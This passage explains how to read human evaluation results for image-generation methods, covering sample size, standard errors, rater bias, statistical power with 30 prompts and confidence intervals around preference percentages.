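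Collecting three ratings per image reduces the raters' errors but doesn't enlarge the sample, which is still 553 images per method, one per prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the raters' acceptance rate was 8.0 percentage points lower for DSearch than for best-of-4, a difference of 2.7 standard errors even without pairing the images by prompt. PSP led best-of-4 by 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 points on the three generators, with unpaired standard errors of 2.9, 2.8 and 2.2. The average lead is 2.4 ± 1.5 points, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The two methods may often have returned the same image, in which case a paired analysis would give a smaller standard error.

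Human scores from separate studies are hard to compare. Guimarães and Perona closely followed an earlier study's instructions, but their raters accepted 53.1% of ordinary SDXL images, compared with 56.6% in the earlier study. That 3.5-point difference is larger than any of PSP's leads over best-of-4.

The question raters answer also limits the conclusion. If they judge only whether images match their prompts, their answers can't show which method makes more attractive pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore asked people three questions: which image they preferred overall, which was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and which matched the text better.

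### What small studies can support

With 30 prompts and no ties, a method has to win at least 21 comparisons, or 70%, to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level. If people truly prefer it 80% of the time, the study has a 94% chance of reaching that threshold. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the chance is about 18%. A small study can therefore detect obvious damage to images, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

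Han and colleagues report that the judge generally preferred ThermoDPO's images on visual quality, while the methods were closer on text accuracy. The automatic scores support the visual quality finding for one rival, FlowDPO, whose training lowered the HPSv3 score from 8.68 to 6.83 at the higher guidance scale. The human judgements add little to that evidence, because an author may recognise the method's style and hope that it wins. Independent raters who don't know which method made which image would avoid this problem, and several ratings per pair would show whether they agree. Han and colleagues used the first 30 test prompts, which at least prevented them from choosing favourable examples.

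A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of comparisons. In a study by Wu, Ruan and colleagues, raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk preferred the team's method, Diffusion-DRO, to a version of Diffusion-DPO 56.67% of the time. With 60 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 69%, which includes a tie (50%), while 600 comparisons would narrow it to 53% to 61% and exclude a tie.
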